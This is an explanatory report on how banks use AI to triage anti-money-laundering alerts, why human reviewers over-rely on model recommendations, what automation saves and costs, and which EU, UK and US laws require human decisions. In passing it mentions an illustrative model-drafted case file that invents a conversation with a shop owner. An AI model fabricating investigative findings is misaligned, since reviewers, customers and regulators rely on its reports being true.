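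A person and a model together are most likely to outperform either one alone when the person knows something the model doesn't. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people using a language model did better than either people or the model alone. They think part of the gain may have come from participants answering the questions they knew and accepting the model's answers to the rest. At the bank, the branch manager may know that the shopkeeper has rented a storeroom for refurbished phones, but a reviewer who reads only the file the model has read doesn't have this advantage.

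### Rare cases are easier to miss

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and have studied it in visual searches such as looking for weapons in X-rays of luggage. People who seldom find anything tend to stop searching sooner, and they need stronger evidence before deciding they have found something.

Some of this caution is reasonable. Suppose a clue is ten times as common in alerts that deserve a report as in harmless ones. An alert with this clue has a 91% chance of deserving a report if half of all alerts do, but only a 29% chance if 4% do. A reviewer should therefore worry less about the same clue when 96% of alerts are harmless.

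It is a mistake to close an alert just because it is "probably fine". If a wrongful report costs $500 and a miss costs $5,000, the reviewer should report any alert with more than about a 9% chance (500 / 5,500) of being a real problem. An alert with a 29% chance is well above that threshold, even though more than two in three reports of such alerts will be wrong.

The effect also matters when deciding whether to review an alert at all. The invented bank assumes that reviewers notice 90% of the alerts that deserve a report. After it closes the 6,000 safest alerts, 388 of the remaining 4,000 deserve a report, so reviewers would miss about 39. If months of false alarms cut that rate to 70%, they would miss about 116, and the extra misses would cost the bank around $390,000 a month.

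Automatic closure saves time and should also help reviewers stay alert, because removing the safest alerts raises the share of remaining alerts that deserve a report from 4% to 9.7%. Among the closed alerts, only about one in 500 deserves a report. Reviewers who check a sample of them are more likely to overlook such a rare case, so the bank may underestimate its own miss rate.

Tests can overstate how well reviewers perform because, like many tests of models, they often contain far more positive cases than occur in practice. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, studied how radiologists respond to such a mix, using equal numbers of mammograms with and without cancer. If a bank tests its investigators on a set in which half the alerts are suspicious and they catch 90% of those, it shouldn't expect them to catch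 the same share in daily work.

### Do explanations help?

The evidence that explanations help reviewers tell good recommendations from bad ones is mixed. Some studies that Ziadeh and Knoche surveyed found that showing evidence against a recommendation made people think about it for longer and feel better informed. Others found only that it gave them more to read. Some explanations also made people more confident in their conclusions, while others raised doubts.

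The findings contradict each other partly because researchers often test explanations on people who would never use the system. Only 12 of the 41 papers in the survey involved the experts the system was meant for. Experts can often judge a case from the raw data, so they may care more about what the system generally gets wrong than about why it flagged a particular customer. An investigator might benefit more from a note that the model often misses links between accounts than from a paragraph about the repair shop.

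Explanations did not eliminate automation bias in the pathology experiment, where the screen showed the cells that the AI had detected and examples of its reasoning. The experts felt more confident with the AI than without it, and the more confident they felt while using it, the more they relied on it. So a bank can't identify its risky decisions by asking reviewers how sure they are. In a study that Beck and colleagues cite, a misleading explanation made people less accurate even when the recommendation was right. The three money-mule analysts found a model's explanations helpful, but a bank would need to compare their decisions with and without the explanations to know whether they helped.

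### What can a bank change?

The reviewer could form a view before seeing the model's recommendation. Ziadeh and Knoche cite studies in which this led to more appropriate reliance on the AI and more accurate decisions. For example, the reviewer would look at the shop's transactions and write "suspicious, check for mail-order sales" before opening the model's report.

However, this step takes up much of the time the model was supposed to save. Suppose a summary cuts the work on a case from 20 minutes to 12. If forming a first view takes six minutes, the bank saves only two minutes instead of eight. It could limit this step to high-value cases, or ask for a quick provisional answer based on a few key records. Reviewers might then stick to a hasty answer, so the bank should test the quick version before relying on it.

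Another option is to show the case for both answers. Half of the participants in Recchia and colleagues' experiment read the model's arguments for each possible answer before questioning the model. They moved less towards the model's preferred answer and did better when that answer was wrong. But this comparison was not one of the planned tests, and their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. By one measure, their stated confidence was also a poorer guide to whether they were right.

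For the repair shop, the model would write one paragraph on why the deposits look like laundering and another on why they look like mail-order sales. If reading both takes two minutes, reading them for 4,000 alerts a month would take about 133 hours. This approach seems worth trying when a miss would be expensive, but it can't help with evidence the model never found.

Telling reviewers to do their own research may not help them catch mistakes. In a second experiment by Recchia and colleagues, participants checked a language model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. People who search for support for a claim will often find some, so the instruction should name something that could prove the claim wrong. For example, "check whether anyone contacted the owner" is a better instruction than "verify the narrative".

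Banks can also make it easier for reviewers to disagree with the system. Beck and colleagues required half of their participants to type in the correct figure whenever they marked one as wrong. These participants marked fewer figures as wrong and accepted more errors. They also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower, but a bank loses more from a miss than from a false alarm. The extra work can be much greater at a bank, where escalating an alert can mean writing several paragraphs while closing it may take one click, especially now that US regulators no longer expect banks to document a decision not to file.

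Beck and colleagues suggest having one group mark errors and another correct them. A bank could let a reviewer escalate the shop's alert with a single click and have a colleague write up the reasons. The colleague would also have to read the file, which might add 20 minutes to each escalated alert but no time to those the reviewer closes.

A bank could also plant test cases with known answers in the queue. Beck and colleagues propose placing deliberately wrong suggestions throughout a task to see whether people notice them, but they did not test this. Each planted case should include a plausible but wrong recommendation, to test whether the reviewer can resist bad advice. Someone must also remove the planted cases before a false report reaches the authorities.

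Adding 80 planted cases to the 4,000 alerts would cost about $2,000 a month in reviewer time, plus the work of inventing them. If reviewers caught 72, the bank could estimate the team's detection rate at 90%, though the true rate might be between about 81% and 95%. With ten reviewers, each would get only eight planted cases a month, too few to judge individual reviewers. Planted cases also make suspicious alerts slightly more common, which might weaken the low-prevalence effect a little.

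Giving reviewers more time is the simplest remedy. Rosbach and colleagues set a ten-second countdown for half of the images. The countdown did not change how often the AI led experts to abandon a correct answer, which happened in 19 of 280 cases both with and without it. But the average error in those cases rose from 19 to 28 percentage points under the countdown, and across all images the experts moved further towards the AI's estimate. A countdown is different from a daily quota, though, and a tired investigator at the end of a long queue may behave differently.

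Giving reviewers more time won't help if they don't use it to check. In the emissions experiment, people spent about as long on wrong figures (54 seconds on average) as on correct ones (55 seconds). The slowest participants caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures.

Still, the invented bank could afford a lighter quota. If reviewers took 20% longer over each of the 4,000 alerts, the cost would rise by $20,000 a month. Preventing four misses would cover that, and would require raising the detection rate by only about one percentage point.

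Bonuses seem less useful. Beck and colleagues offered some participants an extra 75 pence for being among the most accurate 10%, and Recchia and colleagues told half of their participants about a possible £6 bonus for good questioning. Neither bonus made a clear difference. The sums were small, but money also can't help people find errors they don't know how to recognise.

### Reviewers disagree with each other

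All these experiments depend on having a known right answer. A bank usually has only another reviewer's opinion to compare against, and two competent people can disagree about whether the repair shop's deposits are suspicious. Even pathologists looking at the same image often disagree about the share of tumour cells, which was one reason Rosbach and colleagues chose that task.

A high rate of agreement can hide this. Suppose two reviewers read the same 1,000 alerts and each escalates 40, but only 15 of those escalations are the same. Each reviewer has escalated 25 alerts that the other closed, so they disagree on 50 alerts, yet they still agree on 950, or 95%.

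Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement that would occur by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two reviewers who each escalated 4% of alerts at random would agree on 0.96² + 0.04², or about 92.3%, of them. Kappa is therefore (0.95 − 0.923) / (1 − 0.923), or about 0.35, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Roy and colleagues found a similar gap between raw agreement and kappa when they used a language model and a simple text search to label an AI's explanations. The two methods agreed on 265 of 293 explanations, or 90%, but kappa was 0.42.

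Agreement is even less informative if both reviewers have read the same recommendation. Beck and colleagues point out that people who see the same suggestion may agree because they have all accepted the same error. A bank that uses a second reviewer to check the first should therefore hide the model's recommendation and the first reviewer's decision from the second. This check takes as long as a full review, so the bank can do it only for some cases. When the reviewers disagree, the alert may be ambiguous or the bank's guidance on money orders may be unclear, so the bank shouldn't assume that one of them was careless. If the guidance is unclear, rewriting it would do more good than retraining the reviewer.

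## How much does automation save, and what happens to quality?

Software can save a bank money by closing alerts without human review or by shortening each review, but either change can also let more crime through. To see their combined effect, the bank has to count costs and missed crimes across the whole operation, because weighing a single alert's risk against the cost of reviewing it doesn't show that effect.

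### Three ways to run the invented bank

Every figure in this calculation is invented. The bank still receives 10,000 alerts a month, 400 of which should lead to a report, and each review costs $25. If people review every alert and miss 10% of those 400, the bank spends $250,000 a month and fails to report 40 cases.

Now suppose software closes the 5,000 lowest-scored alerts, including 20 that deserve a report. (This classifier is worse than the one in the earlier example, which set aside 6,000 alerts, only 12 of which deserved a report.) Reviewers read the other 5,000 for $125,000 and miss 10% of the 380 deserving alerts that remain, or 38. With the 20 that the software closed, the bank misses 58 cases, 18 more than if reviewers had read every alert. It saves $125,000, or $6,944 per extra miss.

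Finally, suppose a language model prepares a file on each remaining alert, which cuts the cost of a review to $16, but reviewers rely too much on the files and miss 15%. The bank now spends $80,000 and loses 77 cases. In the last row of the table, each miss costs $5,000, as in earlier examples.

| | People review everything | Software closes 5,000 alerts | Software closes 5,000 and prepares files on the rest |
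|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of reviews | $250,000 | $125,000 | $80,000 |
| Deserving alerts closed unread | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Deserving alerts that reviewers miss | 40 | 38 | 57 |
| Total misses | 40 | 58 | 77 |
| Cost of reviews and misses | $450,000 | $415,000 | $465,000 |

Compared with full review, the two changes together save $170,000 and add 37 misses, or about $4,600 saved per extra miss. Automatic closure alone saves $6,944 per extra miss. Adding the prepared files saves another $45,000 but adds 19 misses, or $2,368 per extra miss. If a miss costs $2,000, the bank should make both changes, and if a miss costs $10,000, it should make neither. At $5,000, the bank should close the 5,000 alerts automatically but not use the prepared files. A bank that introduces both changes at once and looks only at the total can't tell when one helps and the other does harm.

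Whether the files save money overall depends almost entirely on the reviewers' miss rate. At $5,000 a miss, a saving of $45,000 covers nine extra misses, so the rate can rise from 10% to about 12.4% before the files cost more than they save. If good files lowered the rate to 8%, the bank would save the $45,000 and also miss about eight fewer cases. The experiments on automation bias suggest that the rate could rise, but a bank can't use them to predict by how much.

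Automatic closure is also riskier than it looks. It is worthwhile only if fewer than about 28 of the 5,000 closed alerts should have been reported, and even a random sample of 1,000 would not let the bank reliably tell whether the total was 28 or 20.

The calculation also leaves out the cost of the software. If licences, computing and extra checks for the prepared files came to $20,000 a month, the files would save $25,000. The reviewers' miss rate could then rise by only 1.3 percentage points before the bank lost money.

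### What the reported savings measure

Banks and their advisers usually publish only part of this calculation. In October 2026, the consulting firm McKinsey forecast that AI agents could reduce the human effort in transaction-monitoring investigations by 30% to 50%, according to *Agentic AI can cut banks’ transaction monitoring workload by up to 50%*, a report from the news agency ANI published in The Tribune. McKinsey also said it had seen banks cut human processing time by more than 40%, but it advises banks on such projects and can choose which results to publicise.

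The example's invented drop from $25 to $16 is a 36% cut, roughly in line with McKinsey's range. But McKinsey's figures cover only the time people spend on investigations, not total cost. If a bank's reviewers spend half their hours on triage and half on investigations, a 40% cut in investigation time reduces their total hours by 20%.

McKinsey's evidence on quality is that AI agents' reports were more complete than analysts' when measured against predefined checklists. A checklist can show that a report has dates, amounts and an account of the customer's explanation, but not that any of these are true. The repair shop draft, with its invented conversation with the owner, would score higher on such a checklist than an honest report that left the explanation blank. Completeness also doesn't show whether the agent was right to recommend closing certain cases, which is where any missed suspicious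 activity would be.

McKinsey expects that 30% to 50% of the agents in a network may have to work on quality assurance and traceability, checking or documenting what the other agents did. This is a share of the agents, not of the budget, so it can't simply be subtracted from the savings. Still, a bank should expect to pay for much more than the agents that investigate.

Hans-Georg Beyer, Commerzbank's chief credit risk officer and former head of compliance, told McKinsey that his team still makes all the judgments. The bank therefore has to keep paying someone to read each file, which limits how much it can save.

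Starling Bank, a British online bank, may have gone further. Its agent takes an alert from the monitoring system, investigates it, writes the audit trail and issues a decision within 17 seconds, according to The Paypers (2026). Starling has not disclosed how much people review these decisions, how many alerts there are, what the false-alarm rate is, or how long investigations took before it used the agent.

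Nobody outside the bank can work out the saving just from knowing that the agent takes 17 seconds per alert, because the saving also depends on how much people review. At that speed, the agent would take about 47 hours to process 10,000 alerts. A person who spent 20 minutes on each would take about 3,300 hours. If a person spends 12 minutes checking each of the agent's decisions, the bank still needs 2,000 hours of human work and saves 40%. If nobody checks them, the bank saves almost all the human work, but the agent's mistakes take effect.

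Starling also has a reason to present its controls as strong. In 2024, the Financial Conduct Authority, a British regulator, fined it the equivalent of about €34 million for failings between 2019 and 2023. Among other things, the bank had screened customers against only part of the UK sanctions list and had no formal method for testing and calibrating its screening systems. Those systems are separate from the new agent, and Starling may have fixed them since. But the same kind of testing would be needed to show whether the agent makes good decisions.

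### Bank of America's threshold

The best evidence of what happens when a bank saves on investigations comes from a case that regulators settled on 13 October 2026. FinCEN fined Bank of America $1.2 billion, and the bank admitted willfully violating the Bank Secrecy Act from 2018 to 2025. The fine includes $750 million owed to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The bank also agreed to pay $11.6 million over apparent sanctions violations.

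The failure resulted from where managers set the threshold and what they did when tests showed it was too high, not from generative AI. In *What A $1.2 Billion Lesson Means For Your AI Strategy*, Crowley and Priamursky (2026) describe systems that followed fixed rules and consider it unclear whether the bank used any AI.

The bank's monitoring system, Event Processor, usually grouped alerts by customer instead of sending them to investigators individually. It gave each alert points and opened a case only when a customer's alerts reached 20 points within 13 months, according to the account of FinCEN's order in Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026). The SEC, the US securities regulator, stated in an order against the bank's brokerage arm, Merrill Lynch, that referrals from employees went into the same scores. If a teller had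 reported the repair shop's money orders, the report would have been added to the shop's other alerts and might not have led to a case.

Staff originally set the threshold at 20 points using their judgement, and it stayed there until December 2023. Some high-risk factors added only one point to a score. When the bank tested groups that scored just below 20, it found that 38% to 45% of them deserved a suspicious activity report. In the Bank Policy Institute's study, a similar share (42%) of the cases that other large banks chose to open led to a report.

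The bank's validation reports repeatedly flagged badly set points and suspicious activity below the threshold. Yet when the bank recalibrated the system in 2021, it lowered the points overall, described the aim as "case load reduction" and treated losing some reports as permissible. In 2023, the head of financial crimes told a senior manager to repeat a test that had exposed gaps, and the conclusion the second time was that the system was "working as intended".

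After the bank lowered the threshold, it reviewed old activity and found that it had failed to file nearly 8,900 reports covering nearly $4 billion, or about $450,000 per report. IBTimes UK's *Bank of America Faces Massive Penalties After Regulators Identify Serious Anti-Money Laundering* (2026) points out that suspicious activity is not proof of a crime, so the $4 billion is not a measure of how much the bank's customers laundered.

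Bank of America expected the new settings to add about 16,000 investigations a month and require 750 more employees, according to UA.News' *Bank of America was fined $1.2 billion for systemic violations of financial* (2026), which cites FinCEN's order. That is about 21 investigations per employee per month, or roughly 7.5 hours each. At the $49 an hour that FinCEN uses in its estimates, each investigation would cost about $370.

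The calculation used for the invented bank also applies to this threshold. If 38% of the groups just below 20 points deserved a report and an investigator would recognise 90% of those, not investigating these groups made financial sense only if a missed report cost less than about $1,100. Nobody at the real bank is known to have chosen that figure, and few people would defend it for activity worth $450,000 on average.

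At $49 an hour, 750 employees cost about $70 million a year, or about $420 million over the six years from 2018 to 2023. This estimate of the total saving is rough because the number of extra investigations would have varied over time, but it fits FinCEN's finding that the bank probably saved hundreds of millions of dollars. The penalty was nearly three times this estimate, though it also covered other violations.

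The 8,900 reports are probably only part of what the bank missed. If a fifth of the 16,000 extra investigations a month led to a report, the bank would file 3,200 more a month and reach 8,900 in less than three months. Either very few of the extra investigations deserve a report, despite the high rates just below the old threshold, or the bank's look-back left out a lot of activity. According to Khaama Press' *Bank of America Faces $1.21 Billion in US Penalties Over Suspicious Transactions*, the settlement requires the bank to have an independent third party review past transactions for anything else that went unreported.

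Lowering the threshold did not solve the staffing problem. According to Crowley and Priamursky, the OCC found that in 2024 the bank had a backlog of 200,000 system-generated alerts with no assigned investigator. If each needed its own investigation, the 750 extra employees would have taken more than a year to clear them. Much of this activity would probably have fallen below the old threshold, so nobody would have counted it as a backlog.

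The OCC had already intervened in December 2024. The findings in its *Consent Order* (2024) included a "systemic failure" to set appropriate thresholds and a failure to provide enough resources for investigations. The bank neither admitted nor denied these findings. The OCC ordered the bank to write down a method for setting thresholds, test the thresholds regularly, and report to the board whenever a bad threshold had kept suspicious activity from review. More than a year later, the OCC found that the bank was still failing to escalate alerts.

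The OCC's 2026 order also shows how hard it is to separate bad thresholds from a lack of staff. Crowley and Priamursky report that between 18% and 44% of the suspicious activity the bank's system captured from 2019 to 2023 was never investigated. Their law firm's *AML Regulatory Roundup* (Lowenstein Sandler, 2026) instead describes the range as activity for which the bank filed no report. It attributes this to the system not creating cases for some of the activity and the bank having too few investigators for the cases it did create. The bank would have needed both a lower threshold and more investigators to fix these problems.

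### What better scores would not have fixed

Some of the activity was noticeable without subtle scoring. Event Processor covered only some of the bank's deposits of money orders and similar instruments, and the bank did not distinguish money orders from the rest. High-risk customers deposited tens of billions of dollars in these instruments with almost no monitoring. Between 2020 and 2025, two online car auction companies received more than 680,000 money orders, which formed about 220,000 suspicious groups worth over $660 million. The money orders in a group often had consecutive numbers and totaled just under $3,000, the amount at which the buyer must show identification. The repair shop's forty money orders could have passed through such a system without triggering an alert.

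In 2022, compliance staff recommended closing the accounts of one of the auction companies after more than 100 money-laundering cases, because the bank could not work out where the company's money came from. The relationship team objected that the company was "a large and valued client", and in March 2023 the bank adopted a plan to reduce the risk instead. Better case files from an investigation agent might not have changed that decision.

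For several years, outside events such as subpoenas and police inquiries prompted more than a third of the bank's investigations. Such investigations often lead to reports, which can make a bank look productive even though someone else did the detection. A bank could similarly overrate an AI system if it measures the system only by how many of its investigations end in a report.

Some errors did come from simple automation. Crowley and Priamursky describe a system that automatically released payments when an alert matched criteria that an analyst had earlier cleared as a false alarm. If the analyst had been wrong, the system could keep releasing payments long afterward. Another setting gave customers with an exempt status zero points for structuring and certain cash-machine risks, however they behaved.

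Crowley and Priamursky conclude that if readable rules can fail for nearly seven years, AI tools whose reasoning is harder to check carry greater risks. Their argument is plausible, though they have an interest in it because they advise clients on this kind of governance. However, the bank's testing had found the problem, so opacity did not cause the long delay in fixing it. Making the system more readable would not have stopped managers from rerunning tests they disliked, and even a more accurate system would have needed a threshold.

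### Customers whose money the bank froze

So far the invented bank's costs include only reviews and misses. They leave out the errors described earlier, in which reviewers wrongly act on 1% of harmless alerts at a cost of $500 each. With full review, these errors affect 96 customers a month. Closing 5,000 alerts automatically cuts that number to about 46, because reviewers never see most of the harmless customers, and saves another $25,000 a month. If the language model's drafts made honest customers look worse and doubled the reviewers' error rate, the number would rise again to about 92.

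The $500 covers the bank's own losses, such as handling a complaint or losing the customer. The customer's losses can be much larger. The repair shop takes about $9,000 a month, mostly in card payments. If the bank froze its account for two weeks, the owner couldn't use about $4,500 in new income or the money already in the account, and he might miss his rent. If every wrongful action led to a freeze that cost the customer $3,000, honest customers would lose $288,000 a month under full review, more than the bank spends on reviewing alerts. Those losses don't appear in the bank's accounts unless a regulator or court makes the bank pay.

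During the pandemic, Bank of America's fraud filters wrongly denied people unemployment insurance and other public benefits that the bank paid out on prepaid cards for 12 states. Some customers suffered losses while their accounts were frozen. In 2022, the OCC (2022) fined the bank $125 million and ordered it to compensate customers, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau fined it another $100 million. Visbanking's *CFPB and OCC Fine BoA $225 Million for Pandemic Era Unemployment Benefit* reports that the bank had to pay customers what the filters had withheld, plus an amount for the harm they suffered during the freeze. The OCC ended its order in June 2026, according to Hill (2026), in *BofA Exits Biden-Era OCC Order Over Pandemic Relief Lapses*.

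The same bank therefore missed thousands of suspicious cases in one part of its business and froze honest people's benefits in another. Making the whole bank stricter or more lenient would have made one of these problems worse.

### Where do the saved hours go?

Automatic closure saves the invented bank $125,000 a month on reviews. The bank can keep the money and employ fewer reviewers, but it would then miss 18 more cases a month than before. It could instead spend some of the money on finding crime.

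A bank can reduce missed cases by giving reviewers more time on the hardest alerts. Suppose the 1,000 highest-scored alerts include 250 that deserve a report, and the bank doubles the review time for them at a cost of $25,000. If this cuts the miss rate on those alerts from 10% to 4%, reviewers catch 15 more cases, at about $1,700 each. The bank now misses 43 cases in total, three more than with full review, and still saves $100,000 a month. The gain depends on reviewers using the extra time to check the evidence.

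The bank could also loosen its detection rules to flag more activity. Suppose this brings in 2,000 new alerts, of which 1% deserve a report. Reviewing them costs $50,000 and catches 18 cases that the bank would otherwise not have known about. The bank now catches 360 cases a month, as many as with full review, for $175,000 instead of $250,000. But it never counted the new cases as misses before, so a manager who looks only at the old alerts will see 18 more misses and not the new cases that offset them.

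These uses of the time can be better than keeping all the savings, but they are harder to defend in a budget meeting because the $125,000 is visible immediately, while the extra cases appear only if someone looks for them. McKinsey presents agents as a way to free experts for complex cases. Starling's chief customer and banking officer, Bernadette Smith, expects compliance to depend on AI agents rather than larger teams of analysts, which suggests that a growing bank might use the savings to avoid hiring. Neither gives figures on what investigators did with the hours they saved.

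Cutting staff is also the hardest choice to reverse. If a bank lays off half its reviewers and then finds that its threshold is too high, it must hire and train new ones before lowering the threshold, or the added cases will wait in a queue. This gives managers a reason to hope that no problems turn up in the next test.

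## Which decisions must a person still make?

The law requires human review for some decisions. For others, a bank can often choose to pay for review only when it prevents larger losses. The legal rules apply to types of decision rather than whole investigations, so the repair shop's case could fall under several of them, since the bank might close the alert, hold the outgoing wires, report the owner or end his account. In general, the law is more likely to require human review when a decision harms the customer than when it lets a possible crime go undetected.

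### Refusing or closing an account in the European Union

The most specific rule is in the EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation of 2024, which applies from 10 July 2027. Under Article 76(5), banks may use AI and other automated processes to make decisions about customers. However, the article requires "meaningful human intervention" in decisions to accept, refuse or end a customer relationship, to carry out or refuse an occasional transaction (one outside a continuing relationship), or to change how thoroughly the bank checks a customer.

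The list includes relaxing the checks on a customer, so a bank could not let a model move the shop to lighter checks by itself. It does not include holding a payment by an existing customer, such as the shop's wires. The same article limits the data these systems may process to what the bank obtained through its customer checks, so the bank would need to establish that those checks cover a web search before an investigation agent looks for the shop's new website.

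The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, already applies. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. It protects individuals, so it would cover the shopkeeper if he trades in his own name, but probably not a company he owns.

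Under Article 22's three exceptions, an organisation may automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. An explanatory passage in the GDPR gives fraud monitoring as an example of what a law may authorise, but the bank can use this exception only if such a law exists.

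The leading judgment on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a loan to a woman identified as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it only supplied scores and that lenders made the decisions. The CJEU, the EU's highest court, held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the score was low.

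The judges wanted to close a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score, and the lender usually could not explain it.

This matters to a bank that buys risk scores from a vendor. If employees close nearly every account that the vendor's model marks for closure, the score may be the legal decision even if an employee confirms each closure. The court did not set a percentage above which this is true. Employees who follow the score 98 times out of 100 may be doing so because it is usually right, so the bank would need evidence of what they examined. It is less certain how the ruling applies to a bank's own model, because the gap arose from having a separate agency and lender. A score that only places the shop's alert in a reviewer's queue should raise fewer problems, since it doesn't affect the customer until someone acts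 on the alert.

Two recent fines show that regulators enforce these rules. Clyde & Co's *Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025) describes a financial firm whose algorithms rejected credit card applicants with good credit, without human oversight. The Hamburg regulator fined the firm for failing to meet its GDPR obligations.

The other fine is much larger and involves suspected fraud. In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the CNIL, the French regulator that worked on the case. The Dutch authority found that no human intervened in the deactivations, including temporary ones for suspected fraud. The temporary ones still counted as significant because a blocked driver can't earn money. A bank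 therefore can't assume that a freeze falls outside Article 22 just because it is temporary. The decision may not be final. Sterling, in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, reports that Uber plans to appeal and says its policies include human reviews.

Article 22 may change. The European Commission has proposed replacing the current rule, which the campaign group EDRi (2026) describes as a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early draft of the member states' response dropped that change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin once the European Parliament has agreed its position.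 The existing Article 22 applies until those negotiations finish.

### The United Kingdom's looser rule

The UK has already loosened its version of Article 22. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change, in force since 5 February 2026, as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Organisations may make most significant decisions this way if they tell the person about the decision and let them respond, contest it and have a human review it.

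Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health records, and to organisations that rely on "recognised legitimate interests", a list of purposes that the law approves in advance. The list includes preventing and detecting crime, so a bank that uses this legal basis for its fraud checks can't let software alone make significant decisions based on the results. To automate those decisions, it would need a different basis, such as ordinary legitimate interests, which requires it to weigh the customer's rights.

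In draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, an automated freeze on a bank account for suspected fraud can be a significant decision (*What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?*, 2026). This example is close to the repair shop's. If no person was meaningfully involved, the customer can ask for a review afterwards. The organisation must act without undue delay, but the ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) gives it up to a month to respond, which would be a long wait for the repair shop's owner, or three months if the request is complex.

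The ICO also rejects occasional spot checks as meaningful human involvement, because some decisions would take effect unchecked. An audit sample helps a bank estimate its error rate, but no person reviews the decisions outside the sample.

The ICO does not treat every automatic step as a decision by the system. If a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, software that rejects the others only applies that decision. A fixed rule that holds every money order above $10,000 may be similar, but a classifier that judges a shopkeeper by his behaviour probably makes a decision of its own. This distinction could still change, as Edwin Coe expects final guidance later in 2026, followed by a statutory code (*AI and recruitment the ICO is watching*).

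### Platform appeals and the AI Act

The EU's Digital Services Act imposes a separate duty on online platforms for appeals. Under Article 20, platforms above a certain size must let users complain when they remove content or suspend an account. Article 20(6) requires platforms to decide these complaints "under the supervision of appropriately qualified staff" and not solely by automated means.

The duty covers only the decision on the complaint, so a platform may still let software remove the original post. It also refers to supervision, but how closely an employee must examine each complaint is open to argument. If a language model drafts the answers and an employee approves them in batches, the platform would have trouble showing that it did not decide the complaints solely by automated means.

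Point 5(b) of Annex III to the EU AI Act classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but excludes systems used to detect financial fraud. The Act's human oversight requirements for high-risk systems therefore do not apply to all fraud detection. This exclusion depends on what the system is for, so a bank that used a fraud score to decide who gets a loan could lose the exclusion.

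Point 5(a) covers systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. A system that stops someone's unemployment payments over suspected fraud could therefore be high-risk, although a bank's fraud detector usually isn't.

### Reporting a suspicion

The United States has no general federal law like Article 22 of the GDPR, and its rules on suspicious activity reports do not expressly require a person to approve each one. The bank has the duty to report and must also name someone responsible for day-to-day compliance. In practice, examiners expect a decision maker with authority, because they regard suspicion as a matter of judgement.

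In Section 6202 of the Anti-Money Laundering Act of 2020, Congress required the Treasury to establish streamlined processes, including automated ones, for filing "noncomplex categories of reports". These must reduce the burden on firms without making the reports less useful to law enforcement. Because the section is an instruction to the Treasury, it doesn't establish which reports a bank's software may file without review.

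It is also hard to say which reports are simple. A structuring report, for example, requires the bank to judge the customer's purpose, even though software can easily find a series of cash deposits just below $10,000. A shop that takes in about $9,500 in cash every Friday would produce the same series of deposits without trying to evade the currency report.

The EU's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation comes closer to naming a person. Under Article 69, the bank must assess its customers' activity against everything it knows, and its compliance officer must send any report to the authorities. But Article 76(5) does not list the decision to report among those that require meaningful human intervention. A compliance officer might satisfy the wording of Article 69 by sending reports that software has prepared, without examining the evidence.

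The Regulation is stricter about records. Banks must keep the assessment, including the circumstances they considered and the result, even if they decide not to report. American banks have no such duty. If a model wrongly clears the repair shop, an EU bank should therefore have a record of why, but an American bank might not.

### Why the customer can't correct a report

A customer can normally correct a mistake by explaining what happened, but not in a suspicion report, because the bank must keep it secret from him. Article 73 of the EU Regulation forbids a bank to tell customers that it has reported them or even assessed their transactions for suspicion. Article 76(5) gives customers the right to have an automated decision explained and to challenge it, "except in relation to a report". American law also bars banks from telling customers about reports.

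Suppose an EU bank reports the shopkeeper and later closes his account. The closure requires meaningful human intervention, and he can ask for an explanation. But the bank can't tell him it suspected that the money orders were part of a fraud. The wording doesn't make clear how much of the closure the exception for reports covers. Even if the bank must explain the closure, it may have to leave out the one suspicion he could disprove with his invoices for refurbished phones.

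The bank can still ask the customer about unusual deposits as part of its normal checks, as long as it does not reveal the suspicion. Someone should consider asking before the decision, because the customer may never get a useful chance to explain afterwards. A lawsuit is unlikely to help him either, because the Regulation protects a bank from liability for reporting in good faith, even if no crime took place.

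### When nobody has opened the file

Whether a person has looked at a file can also affect what the police may do with it. In *United States v. Wilson* (2021), Google's software flagged four images attached to a user's email as child sexual abuse material because their hashes, or digital fingerprints, matched those of images that employees had classified earlier. Google reported the files without anyone opening them. A police officer then opened them without a warrant and used what he saw to obtain search warrants.

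The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution restricts searches by the government, but not by private companies. Under the private search doctrine, the police may repeat a search that a private party has already made, as long as they don't go further. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the officer had gone further than Google by opening the files and seeing what was in them. From the match, he had known only what kind of image to expect. The court threw out the conviction.

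The Fifth and Sixth Circuits disagree with the Ninth. In *United States v. Reddick* (2018), the Fifth Circuit held that opening a file with a matching hash did not significantly expand the company's search. The Sixth Circuit ruled similarly in *United States v. Miller* (2020), because the match made it virtually certain that the file was a copy of one an employee had viewed. In *United States v. Maher* (2024), the Second Circuit sided with the Ninth on the private search doctrine but allowed the evidence because the police had acted in good faith. Courts can therefore treat the same unopened file differently in California, which is in the Ninth Circuit, and Texas, which is in the Fifth.

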